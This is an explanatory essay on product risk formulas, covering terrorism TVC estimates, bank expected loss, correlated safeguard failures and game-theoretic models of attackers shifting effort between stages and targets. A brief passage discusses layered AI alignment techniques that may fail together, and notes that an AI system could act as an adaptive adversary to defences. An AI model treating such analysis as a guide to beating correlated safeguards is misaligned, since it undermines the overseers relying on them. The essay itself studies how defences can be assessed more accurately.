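# Do multiplied risk estimates hold against adversaries who adapt?

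## Risk as a product, and what the multiplication assumes

Risk analysts often estimate a danger by breaking it into parts and multiplying them. An insurer multiplies the yearly chance of a fire by the cost of the damage. A government agency may multiply the chance of a terrorist attack by the chance that the attack succeeds and by the loss if it does. The result is a product estimate, and each quantity multiplied, whether a probability, a frequency or a size of loss, is a factor. Product estimates are common in bank regulation, engineering and counterterrorism, and researchers now also use them for dangers from artificial intelligence (AI).

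Much of the method comes from engineering, where the hazard is a worn valve or a flood. Unlike a flood, an attacker can study the defences and respond to them, as when a burglar sees a new lock on the front door and tries a window. An adaptive adversary is a person, organisation or AI system that observes or predicts the defences and chooses its actions accordingly. Whether a multiplied risk estimate stays accurate against such an adversary depends on what the analyst takes the multiplication to mean, because the same formula can express anything from a truism to a forecast of the adversary's behaviour.

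### Three product formulas

Most multiplied risk estimates are based on expected loss, the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $10,000 have the same expected loss, $10,000, even though a small firm might much prefer the certain loss. Analysts still usually start with expected loss because it lets them compare and add up very different dangers.

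For terrorism the standard product is the TVC formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND, 2005) defines threat as the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it occurs. Consequence is the expected size of the damage, given an attack that does some. If the yearly chance of attack is 20%, the chance that an attack does damage is 50%, and the expected loss from a damaging attack is $100 million, multiplying the three gives a risk of $10 million a year. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the idea that risk is some function of the three terms as a "philosophically suitable framework", which leaves open whether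 the function is a product.

Banks use a formula of the same shape for loans:

Expected loss = chance of default × share lost × exposure

Exposure is the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults, and the share lost is the part of that amount the bank cannot recover, for instance by selling collateral. On a loan of $1 million with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss share, the expected loss is $8,000. The formula appears in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), which explains the reasoning behind international rules on how much capital banks must hold. The same three components still appear in the 2026 text of those rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

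The last formula concerns a plan whose stages must all succeed:

P(plan succeeds) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2) × … × P(last stage)

Here P means "the probability that". The result is a probability, which an analyst can multiply by a loss to get an expected loss. Mueller (2008) applies this reasoning to a terrorist nuclear bomb in *The Atomic Terrorist*. The plotters must obtain highly enriched uranium, recruit specialised scientists and keep the project secret for a long time, and Mueller concludes that the likelihood of success is vanishingly small. The probability falls quickly as stages are added. Ten stages with even odds give about one chance in a thousand, and twenty give about one in a million.

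### Why analysts decompose

Small questions are often easier to answer than large ones. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested how much this helps by randomly assigning 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by answering smaller questions whose answers multiply to the total. They used ten quantities in all and scored each answer by its error ratio. A ratio of 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low.

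For six large and uncertain quantities, decomposition lowered the error ratio by a median of about 20. Direct guesses at the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were typically off by a factor of 93, and decomposed guesses by a factor of 1.9. For four smaller quantities, decomposition on balance made the estimates worse. The typical error for yearly immigration from Argentina rose from a factor of about 5 to about 47. People disagreed about each part as widely as about the total, so splitting the problem didn't help. MacGregor and Armstrong also point out that errors in the same direction compound. Two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high.

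These results give some support to decomposing the tiny probability of a catastrophe, where intuition is weak. The support is only by analogy, because the extreme quantities in the experiment were all large numbers, and all were settled facts that no opponent was trying to change.

Decomposition also helps people find out what they disagree about. The RAND monograph describes disputes over which American cities face the most terrorism risk. One side points to intelligence about terrorists' preferred targets, another to a nuclear plant that would be a logical target even without such intelligence, and a third to a chemical store close to a population centre. These arguments are about threat, vulnerability and consequence respectively. Once each side puts numbers on all three, they can see which estimates differ.

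Willis and colleagues give the further reason that each factor matches a kind of countermeasure. Intelligence work and action against terrorist groups reduce threat, hardening a target reduces vulnerability, and emergency preparation reduces consequence. This reason causes the most trouble later, because people may then calculate a countermeasure's value directly from the formula.

### Four claims in one formula

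An analyst who writes down a product may be making any of four claims, and they need very different amounts of support.

| Claim | What it requires | Can an adversary break it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chain rule: the probability that all the events happen is the first probability times each later one, given the earlier events | Nothing | No |
| 2. Independence: the same result follows from each probability taken alone | The events are independent | Yes |
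| 3. Averages: the average of a product equals the product of the averages | The factors have zero covariance | Yes |
| 4. Safeguards: halving one factor halves the risk | The other factors stay put | Yes |

For three events A, B and C, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

The upright bar means "given that". P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened, and is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A). When these definitions are substituted into the right-hand side, everything cancels except P(A and B and C), so the rule follows from arithmetic alone. An adversary can change the probabilities, and an analyst can get them wrong, but the true probabilities always obey the rule.

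With RAND's definitions, the TVC formula is safe in this sense because vulnerability is conditional on an attack, and consequence is conditional on an attack that does damage. Problems arise when analysts fill in the terms from separate sources that don't use these conditions. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticizes the formula for, among other faults, not adjusting for correlations among the three terms.

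### From the chain rule to independence

A marginal probability is the probability of an event regardless of whether the others happen. Replacing P(B|A) and P(C|A,B) with the marginals P(B) and P(C) gives the familiar product P(A) × P(B) × P(C). In general, this is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that learning that one or two of them happened does not change the probability of any other.

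Mueller's abstract describes the obstacles to a terrorist bomb as a series of "independent barriers". If "independent" means only that the obstacles are separate, it has no bearing on how to combine their probabilities. If it means that the probabilities are independent, the claim is questionable. A group that has obtained highly enriched uranium is probably richer or better organised than most, so it is more likely than the average group to recruit the scientists, and multiplying marginal probabilities gives too low an estimate. Dependence can also make the estimate too high, since a group large enough to recruit a team of scientists may find secrecy harder. A defender of a long-chain estimate can answer both points by showing that each probability was conditional on success at all the earlier stages, because the chain rule then justifies multiplying them without assuming independence.

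The same problem arises in defence, where the events are failures of safeguards. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one can hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider layers made up of techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, and show that the overall risk depends heavily on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies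 where dependence is likely but doesn't measure it.

Software engineers have measured how often programs fail together. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, independence implies that both fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that such claims are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, programs written separately to do the same job tended to fail together, although a pair was still much more reliable than one program. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody, so one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended a mathematical model of this effect and showed that using different development methods makes joint failure less likely.

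Programs written by AI models behave in much the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that covered twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

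### One capable attacker in ten

Dependence between safeguards can go unnoticed. Suppose a system has three safeguards and each fails against 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in a thousand attacks.

Now suppose that the attackers differ. One in ten is highly capable and beats each safeguard with probability 0.9. The rest beat each safeguard with probability 0.011. Against any particular attacker the three safeguards succeed or fail independently, so there is no hidden wiring between them. The failure rate of each safeguard is still about 10%:

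0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.10

The probability that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.011³ ≈ 0.073

All three safeguards fail in 7.3% of attacks, about 73 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these successful attacks come from the capable tenth of attackers. Someone who tested each safeguard separately against a representative sample of attackers would find that each fails 10% of the time, but would not see that the failures are correlated.

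The chain rule gives the right answer here if the analyst has the conditional probabilities. After the first safeguard fails, the probability that the attacker is capable rises from 10% to 90%. The second safeguard then fails with probability 0.811, and after two failures the third fails with probability 0.899. The product 0.1 × 0.811 × 0.899 is again about 0.073.

Adding more safeguards of the same quality helps very little. If failures were independent, a fourth safeguard would cut the joint failure rate to a tenth. Against this mixture of attackers, it lowers the rate only from 7.3% to about 6.6%, because a capable attacker beats the new safeguard nine times in ten. It would take 44 safeguards in total to reach the one-in-a-thousand rate that the simple product gives for three.

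### Multiplying averages

Factors in a risk estimate are often averages over many years, places or attackers. For two varying quantities X and Y, with E standing for "the average of", the exact relation is:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

The last term, the covariance, is the average of X's deviation from its mean multiplied by Y's deviation from its mean. It is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Multiplying the averages is correct only when the covariance is zero. Zero covariance is generally a weaker condition than independence, but the two are equivalent when X and Y only record whether two events happened, as 1 or 0.

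Littlewood and Strigini apply this relation to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. Each kind of attack has some probability of evading detector A and some probability of evading detector B. The chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of the two miss rates across attacks. For two of the safeguards in the capable-attacker example, the product is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.071, so simple multiplication omits a term about seven times as large as the product. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was also much larger than the product in some software experiments.

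Covariance can also help the defender. Suppose detector A misses 2% of email attacks and 18% of web attacks, detector B misses 18% of email attacks and 2% of web attacks, and the two kinds are equally common. Each detector misses 10% of attacks on average, so the simple product is 1%. But if their misses are independent within each kind, both miss the same attack only 0.36% of the time. A defender may therefore do better with two detectors that miss different kinds of attack than with the two that score best alone.

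In banking, by contrast, the covariance between the default rate and the share of each defaulted loan that is lost is usually positive. For example, a bank might have 1% of borrowers default in good years and lose 20% of each defaulted loan, but in equally common bad years have 5% default and lose 60%. The averages are 3% and 40%, and their product is 1.2% of the amount lent. The true average loss is 1.6%, a third higher, because the high default rates and high loss shares occur in the same years.

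Altman, Brady and colleagues (2002), in *The Link between Default and Recovery Rates*, simulated a portfolio of 250 loans, running 100,000 scenarios under each of three assumptions about the share of a loan lost in default. With the share fixed at 30%, the expected loss was 463 on their scale. When the share varied randomly around 30%, independently of the economy, the expected loss was practically the same, at 458. When the share rose and fell with the economic conditions that also drove defaults, this covariance raised the expected loss to 598, about 29% more than with a fixed share.

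The 29% is probably near the top of the plausible range, because the simulation tied the loss share perfectly to the state of the economy. Altman and colleagues cite some researchers who found a correlation of only about −0.2 between default rates and the share of a bond's value that investors recover, and others who found almost none over their longest study period. In their own regressions on American corporate bonds, however, a single variable explained up to 60% of the yearly variation in recoveries.

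The Basel Committee dealt with the problem by changing the factors. Where losses per default tend to rise in recessions, banks must report a "downturn" loss share, which the capital formula multiplies by the chance of default under similarly bad conditions. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a similar approach for detectors. They would sort attacks into types within which at least one detector's miss rate is nearly constant, multiply the miss rates within each type, and average the results, weighted by how common each type is.

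An attacker who prefers some targets to others can create covariance between the chance of a successful attack and the loss it causes. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 million at one site and $90 million at another, and the average chance of a successful attack is 5% per site. Multiplying the averages gives 5% × $50 million, or $2.5 million per site. If the attacker always chooses the $90 million site, the chances are zero and 10%. The average is still 5%, but the expected loss is $4.5 million per site.

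### Judging a safeguard

Suppose an analyst has avoided all these errors and has an accurate TVC estimate for one site: a 20% chance of attack, a 50% chance that an attack causes damage, and a $100 million loss, for a risk of $10 million a year. New barriers would cut the chance of damage to 25%. According to the formula, the risk falls to $5 million a year, so the barriers are worth $5 million a year.

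That conclusion assumes that the barriers will not change the chance of attack or the size of the loss. The original estimate cannot show this, because its three factors describe only the site as it is now. If the barriers also discourage half of the attackers, the site's risk drops to $2.5 million, and the formula has understated their benefit. If the attackers instead bring a bomb that does twice the damage, the risk returns to $10 million, with no net benefit from the barriers. The chain rule holds for the site both before and after the barriers are added, but it does not show how the factors change between the two.

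This claim can also fail for ordinary hazards. A sprinkler system reduces the damage from fire and adds some from water. But an engineer can usually find such side effects by testing, and they do not grow because someone benefits from them. With an adversary, the other factors often change because of the safeguard itself. The RAND report describes the threat of terrorism as adapting to conditions that affect an attack's chance of success, so threat depends partly on vulnerability. It warns that terrorists could respond to countermeasures in New York City by striking less-protected places. The barriers would then reduce New York's risk by more than the country's.

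### Common causes and adaptive adversaries

A common cause is a single condition that makes several safeguards fail together. A recession is a common cause of defaults and poor recoveries, and a power cut is a common cause of failure for every alarm on the same circuit. The highly capable attackers in the example above are also a common cause, but they don't adapt. One attacker in ten is highly capable whatever the defender does, so an analyst who learns the proportions can calculate the true failure rate once and keep using it.

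The internet's root name servers, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, show where this stops being enough. At that time there were thirteen around the world, and the system could keep working as long as one survived. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so the chance of losing all thirteen to them is negligible. Physically attacking every site would take an enemy about thirteen times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers shared a software defect, an attacker could enter all of them with little more effort than entering one. Such a defect is a common cause, and it might lie dormant for years if only accidents could trigger it, but an attacker has a motive to search for it.

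The pair of detectors with different blind spots can illustrate how the attackers' search affects an estimate. If 2% of the attacks on record were of a third kind, which each detector independently misses half the time, about 0.85% of past attacks would get past both detectors. If attackers then discovered the third kind and used nothing else, 25% would get past both. The detectors' miss rates for each kind of attack would be unchanged. Only the mixture of attacks would change, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as "under the control of attackers".

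Economies also react to banks, since stricter capital rules in a recession can reduce lending and deepen the recession. But a recession does not look for the loans that a bank has misjudged. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, emphasise that terrorists can seek out information and research different options before deciding what to do. The US Department of Homeland Security calls this kind of danger "adaptive risk". Its 2010 definition, recorded in the IADC Lexicon's *Adaptive Risk* entry, covers threats that humans cause intentionally, and the annotation refers to people who can change their behaviour in reaction to protective measures. The definition mentions only humans, but the same problem for multiplied estimates arises with any adversary that can react, which could include an AI system.

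The best way to divide the same limited defensive resource among the same sites depends on whether the threat is chance or a strategic opponent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved both versions of this problem in *Nature plays with dice*. In their model, the best policy against chance concentrates the resource on priority sites, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads it to protect the most vulnerable sites.

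## What happens when an attacker moves effort between factors

A new safeguard can change the other factors because the attacker reacts to it. One such reaction is effort shifting, in which the attacker moves limited resources, such as time, money or skilled people, between stages, targets or methods. How much this disturbs a product estimate depends largely on whether the attacker faces stages or alternatives. The attacker must succeed at every stage, as when a thief has to get through a door and then open a safe, but needs only one of the alternatives, as when the thief can rob either of two shops.

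### Effort against hardness

The small model below is an original illustration, and its numbers describe no real attacker. A thief has 10 units of effort, which might be days of preparation. Each obstacle has a hardness d, and effort e overcomes it with this probability:

P(success) = e / (e + d)

An attacker who makes no effort always fails, one whose effort equals the hardness has an even chance, and no amount of effort guarantees success. Against a hardness of 5, the first 5 units of effort raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.5, and the next 5 raise it only to 0.667.

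Economists call such a formula a contest success function. Gordon Tullock introduced this one in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege such as a monopoly licence. It has since been used in security. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) consider it well suited to cybersecurity investment problems.

The formula also describes a race. In *Resource allocation in two-layered cyber-defense*, Atkinson and Kress (2023) model an intruder trying to penetrate a layer of a computer network before the defender detects the intrusion. They assume that the time each side needs is random and follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long the race has lasted. The intruder's probability of winning is then the intruder's rate of progress divided by the sum of the two sides' rates. If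 effort sets the intruder's rate and hardness sets the defender's, this is Tullock's formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce the family that includes this formula. That makes it a reasonable default, although no derivation shows that a particular lock or firewall behaves this way.

### A door and a safe

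Suppose the door and the safe each have hardness 5. The thief's best plan is to spend 5 units on each, and the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once the thief has chosen a split, the two outcomes are independent, so multiplying their probabilities is valid.

The owner now fits a better door, with hardness 15. If the thief keeps to the even split, the chance of getting through the door falls to 5/20, or 0.25, and the chance of reaching the contents of the safe falls to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. An analyst who changed only the door's factor would predict this result. But the thief can do better by moving effort from the safe to the door. The best split is about 5.73 units on the door and 4.27 on the safe, which raises the chance to 0.276 × 0.461 = 0.127. The analyst's prediction is too low by less than 2%.

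The analyst's predictions for the separate factors are further off than the prediction for their product. The thief gets through the door about 10% more often than predicted and opens the safe about 8% less often, so the two errors nearly cancel when multiplied. Someone who looked only at the safe's record after the new door was installed would conclude that the safe had become stronger, though it hadn't changed.

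Atkinson and Kress solved the same problem for two layers of network defence, and their formula gives the same split. The attacker must pass both layers, and so can't neglect either. Atkinson and Kress found that an attacker facing fixed defences should divide effort almost evenly over a wide range of conditions. The split becomes lopsided only when the attacker is very strong in one layer and the layers also differ greatly.

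### Why the shift gains so little

Part of the explanation is the envelope theorem from economics. When the thief has already found the best split, moving a little effort barely changes the chance of success, just as a small step at the top of a smooth hill barely changes your height. With both hardnesses at 5, moving half a unit of effort from the safe to the door lowers the chance only from 0.25 to 0.248.

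Write P(e, d) for the chance of success when the thief spends e on the door and the door has hardness d, and write e* for the best choice of e. As d changes, the thief's best achievable chance changes at the rate:

dP/dd = ∂P/∂d + (∂P/∂e) × (de*/dd)

The first term on the right is the direct effect of a harder door, with effort held fixed. The second term, the effect of shifting effort, is zero because ∂P/∂e is zero at the best split. An analyst who ignores the shift therefore gets almost the right answer for small changes. If the door's hardness rises from 5 to 6, the fixed-effort prediction for P is 0.2273 and the true value is 0.2274. By shifting effort, the thief recovers less than 1% of the drop in P.

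The theorem covers only small changes, so it can't fully explain the result of tripling the door's hardness. The rest of the explanation is that the thief must get through both the door and the safe. At the even split, adding effort on the new door raises his chance of success at a rate of 15% per unit, but taking that effort from the safe lowers it by 10% per unit. The net gain starts at only 5% per unit and falls to zero once he has moved 0.73 units. Even if the owner made the door almost impregnable, the best reallocation would raise the thief's tiny chance by only about 7% relative to an even split.

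The argument holds only if the thief's original split of effort was a good one. Suppose the thief had been making a mistake by spending 8 units on the door and 2 on the safe, for a 0.176 chance of success. With the new door, the same split would give 0.099. If the door prompts the thief to rethink the whole plan, the chance is instead 0.127, which is 28% above the predicted 0.099. A safeguard can therefore lose part of its value if it prompts an attacker to find a better attack that was already available.

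Another exception arises when one stage is worth something by itself. Atkinson and Kress consider an intruder who can stop after the outer layer and take a partial reward, for instance by downloading emails instead of research files. When both sides divide their effort between the layers at the same time and are equally strong in both, the intruder always aims for the inner layer if the partial reward is below 37.5% of the full one. Above that level, the layers become partly alternatives, because the intruder sometimes puts everything into the outer layer and stops there.

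### Two shops

Now suppose the thief has time to rob only one of two shops, north and south. Both have hardness 5, so the full 10 units of effort succeed with probability 10/15, or 0.667, at either. The thief has no reason to prefer one, and the attempts in the police records are split evenly between them.

The north shop raises its hardness to 15, which cuts the chance of success there to 10/25, or 0.4. An analyst who keeps the 50:50 threat split from the records predicts an overall success rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.533. But the thief now goes to the south shop every time, so the rate stays at 0.667. The investment is good for the north shop's owner, but it does not reduce the combined risk and it doubles the south shop's risk.

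The envelope theorem does not justify holding the threat fixed here because the thief's choice is all or nothing. A thief who is indifferent between two shops will abandon one if it is hardened even slightly, and the threat there drops from 50% to zero. If the shops had differed from the start, the analyst's fixed-threat calculation would have been correct up to a point. With the north shop's hardness at 5 and the south shop's at 8, the thief always picks the north. Raising the north shop's hardness to 8 then lowers the risk from 0.667 to 0.556, as the calculation predicts. Hardening it further does not reduce the risk unless the south shop improves too.

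The result is less extreme if the thief can attempt both shops on the same night and needs only one success. With both at hardness 5, the thief does best by spending 5 units on each, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After the north shop's improvement, the fixed-effort prediction is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, but the thief can raise the probability to 0.667 by spending everything on the south shop. Hardening the north shop therefore reduces the overall risk by two-thirds of the predicted amount. The analyst's error is smaller when the thief can divide effort in any proportion, but it is still much larger than for the door and the safe.

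Published models of strategic attack usually describe these arrangements in terms from reliability engineering. A series system stops working if any component fails, so its components are alternatives for an attacker. A parallel system stops only if all its components fail, so they are stages. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, analysed both with Tullock's formula and let the attacker and defender each decide how much to spend on every component. In the series system, when one component becomes more expensive to attack, the attacker spends more on the others. In the parallel system, the attacker spends less on the others, because disabling them is worth less if the expensive component is likely to hold. As in the examples of the shops and the safe, attackers substitute strongly between alternatives and only weakly between stages.

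Hausken also reports a case in which both sides have fixed budgets and attack costs twice as much as defence. If the attacker needs only one of two components, the attack still succeeds with probability 5/9. The toy model gives the same figure for a thief with 5 units of effort to use on two shops, each of hardness 5. If the thief had to pass both of two stages of that hardness, the probability of success would be 1/9.

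*Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) used game theory to look for the best defences of such systems. According to Hausken, the defender of a series system in that paper equalises the expected damage from attacks on different components. The example of the shops shows why, since money spent protecting a target that the attacker already avoids is wasted. Bier and colleagues also point out that a less valuable component may deserve more protection than a valuable one if it is more likely to be attacked.

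### Thresholds

Some obstacles yield only when effort reaches a threshold. For example, a ladder is useless if it is too short to reach the window. Suppose the door and the safe work this way, and each has a threshold, or hardness, of 5. The thief then spends 5 on each and always succeeds.

The owner then moves one unit of hardness from the safe to the door, leaving the safe at 4 and the door at 6. A thief who keeps the even split always fails at the door, but one who spends 6 units on the door and 4 on the safe always succeeds. An analyst who held effort fixed would multiply 0 by 1 and conclude that the theft cannot succeed, even though the contents are no better protected against a thief who can change the split. To defeat every possible split, the total hardness must exceed the thief's 10 units, as it would with hardnesses of 6 and 5.

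Hausken uses a more general formula that connects the gradual contest with the threshold:

P(success) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + dᵐ)

The number m measures the intensity of the contest. At m = 0 effort makes no difference, at m = 1 the formula is the one above, and as m grows the formula approaches a step function in which the stronger side always wins. In Hausken's examples, trenches and machine guns kept intensity low in the First World War because neither side could easily gain an advantage, while aircraft and tanks raised it in the Second World War by letting armies concentrate their firepower.

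The analyst's error grows with intensity. With the door at 6 and the safe at 4, adjusting the split barely helps the thief when m = 1, raising the chance only from 0.2525 to 0.2534. When m = 10, it roughly doubles the chance, from 0.126 to 0.258. The envelope theorem still holds for sufficiently small changes, but the thief's chance is now nearly flat only very close to the best split, so moving a single unit of hardness is no longer a small change.

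The contest intensity, m, also determines whether an attacker should spread effort over alternatives. Against two shops of hardness 5, when one success is enough, dividing the effort equally gives a 0.75 chance of success for any m. Putting everything into one shop gives 0.667 when m = 1 but 0.8 when m = 2. An analyst who assumes the wrong division of effort will therefore underestimate the attacker even if every hardness is correct. In *Defending simple series and parallel systems with imperfect false targets* (Peng, Levitin and colleagues, 2010), the attacker also chooses how many targets to strike. It ignores any decoys it has detected and attacks the number of remaining targets that maximises expected damage.

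### Testing each stage separately

Security testers often examine one safeguard at a time. If they attack the original door with 10 units of effort, they get through with probability 0.667. If they then attack the safe with a fresh 10 units, they have the same probability of success. Multiplying gives 0.667 × 0.667 = 0.444, well above the true 0.25. Each test is accurate, but the product applies to a thief with 20 units of effort, 10 for each safeguard.

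The overestimate grows with the number of stages. With five stages of hardness 5, testing each one separately at full strength gives an estimated success rate of 13%. A thief who has to divide 10 units of effort among the five succeeds about 0.2% of the time, so the estimate is roughly 70 times too high. Separate tests can also understate the benefit of an improvement. For the door and safe, the estimated risk falls by 40% with the new door, from 0.444 to 0.267, but the actual risk falls by 49%.

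The opposite mistake is to test with too little effort. Testers who spend only 2 units on each of the two original stages succeed with probability 0.286 at each, for a product of 0.082, about a third of the true figure. Testers with a realistic total can also underestimate the risk if they divide their effort badly. If they spend 8 units on the door and 2 on the safe, the product is 0.176. A low success rate in testing may therefore mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the testers were weak or put their effort in the wrong place.

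Testing each factor separately against the attacker's full strength is correct when the attacker can use the same effort twice. Atkinson and Kress mention that people who can hack one layer of a network may also be able to hack the next. An administrator's stolen password might also open both layers. In the toy model, a thief whose 10 units all count at both stages succeeds with probability 0.444. Before multiplying, an analyst needs to know which resources the attacker uses up and which can be reused.

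When the thief can visit only one of the two shops, it is also right to test each shop at full strength, as long as testers take the higher result rather than the average. For stages that compete for effort, testers could measure success at several levels of effort, such as 2.5, 5 and 7.5 units, and then look for the split that is best for the attacker. This requires an estimate of the attacker's total resources, which may be the hardest number to obtain.

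### Which way the errors go

Whether the multiplied estimate is too high or too low depends on why the factors vary together. In the table, attackers differ in strength, in how they divide their effort, or in which target they choose. "Product of averages" is the estimate an analyst with separate records for each factor might get by multiplying the average rates.

| What varies | Product of averages | True success rate |
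|---|---:|---:|
| Half the attackers have 5 units and half have 15; all split evenly between two stages of hardness 5 | 0.218 | 0.236 |
| All attackers have 10 units; half split them 8:2 and half 2:8 between the same two stages | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| Each attacker picks the weaker of two targets, with hardness 15 and 5 | 0.533 | 0.667 |

When attackers differ in strength, the factors rise and fall together and the simple product is too low, as with the earlier mixture of ordinary and highly capable attackers. With a fixed budget, an attacker who spends 8 units on the door has only 2 left for the safe, so success at one goes with failure at the other and the product is too high. When attackers can choose their target, the product is again too low, because it uses the average chance of success across the two targets, 0.533, while every attack takes place at the weaker one.

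Real records are likely to mix these effects. Strong attackers may succeed at both stages, while each attacker also shifts effort from one stage to the other. These tendencies can cancel out, so an analyst who finds no correlation between the stages might conclude that they are independent. A correlation could appear if attackers' budgets or the way they split their effort changed, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

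### When both sides choose their effort

The thief's 10 units are themselves an assumption. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) describes the general problem, in which defences change how an attacker's chance of success depends on effort, and the attacker then decides how much effort to spend on each component. This is hard to solve, so the paper discusses two simplifications. An analyst can fix the attacker's effort and let defences lower the chance of success, or fix the chance of success and let defences raise the attacker's cost. Azaiez and Bier chose the second, with a defender who tries to make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. They acknowledge that it suits some computer attacks poorly, because those cost the attacker almost nothing.

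Cost matters because an attacker can respond to a safeguard by giving up. Suppose the thief pays 1 for each unit of effort, and the contents of the original safe are worth 40. The best attack still uses 5 units on the door and 5 on the safe, but its expected profit is 0.25 × 40 − 10 = 0. Any hardening then makes every attack a loss. A thief who cares only about expected profit would not attack, so the new door would eliminate the risk instead of halving it. Few real cases would be this dramatic, because in this example the best attack only breaks even before the hardening.

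The results are less certain once the defender also reacts. Hausken looked for a pair of spending plans in which each side does the best it can given the other's plan. When the equations gave one side an expected loss, Hausken assumed that side would spend nothing and its opponent would win with an arbitrarily small effort. Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, object that this can't be stable, because the side that gave up could then win by spending slightly more than its opponent.

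Kovenock and Roberson show that Hausken's solution needs restrictive conditions. If cost relative to the value of winning is the same for both sides, the intensities of all the contests must add to no more than 2. Two components, each with intensity m = 1, meet this condition, but three do not. They argue that many later papers by Levitin and Hausken inherit the problem because they assume that each side should divide its effort evenly among identical components. Hausken replied in *Strategic defense and attack for series and parallel reliability systems* (2012), describing Kovenock and Roberson's work as a replication of the original equations.

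The objection weakens the support that Hausken's formulas give to precise predictions about series and parallel systems, especially large ones. It does not affect the thief in the toy model, who faces fixed defences, or rule out stable plans when both sides have fixed budgets. For stages with m = 1, Atkinson and Kress proved that a unique solution exists for any number of layers.

When no fixed pair of plans is stable, each side has to randomise. Paarporn and Marden describe a game in which the larger effort always wins and the attacker needs only one breach. The defender chooses a random level of protection and applies it equally everywhere, while the attacker concentrates on one vulnerability chosen at random. With n vulnerabilities, the defender's chance of success is the same as in a single contest against an attacker with n times the budget. If the budgets are equal, the defender succeeds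 25% of the time with two vulnerabilities and 5% of the time with ten. These results show a stronger form of the advantage that Hausken found for attackers of series systems. Kovenock and Roberson likewise find, in work on networks, that the attacker strikes one randomly chosen minimal set of nodes whose loss would disconnect the network.

Preventing the attacker from moving resources between methods may not help much. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) analyses attackers with a separate budget for each type of attack, such as phishing and malware. If the defender has 10 units that work equally well against both types, and the attacker has 5 units for each, the paper's formula gives the defender a 25% chance of success, the same as if the attacker had 10 units to use freely. The game limits only average spending,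 so the attacker can save up each resource and strike with one at a time. If the attacker's budgets are 9 and 1 instead, the defender's chance rises only to about 31%.

Multiplying survival rates can also give the wrong answer when attacks are randomised. In Paarporn and Marden's game with equal budgets and two vulnerabilities, a breach occurs 75% of the time. The attacker never strikes both vulnerabilities at once, so by symmetry each one falls 37.5% of the time and holds 62.5% of the time. Multiplying those two survival rates gives the defender a 39% chance of success, but the true chance is 25%. The attacker's decision to strike only one vulnerability makes their failures dependent, even if the two share no defect or power supply.

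## Fault trees, attack trees and the choice of the weakest path

Most real systems combine stages and alternatives. A burglar may be able to enter by a door or a window, but must open the safe either way. Engineers have drawn such combinations as trees since the 1960s, at first to study accidental machine failures, and security analysts later adapted the trees to attacks. AND means much the same in both kinds of tree, but OR differs because chance determines which part of a machine fails, while an attacker chooses which alternative to try.

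### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. Analysts of bioterrorism have used event trees, which run forwards from a starting event. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to analyse the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on the method.

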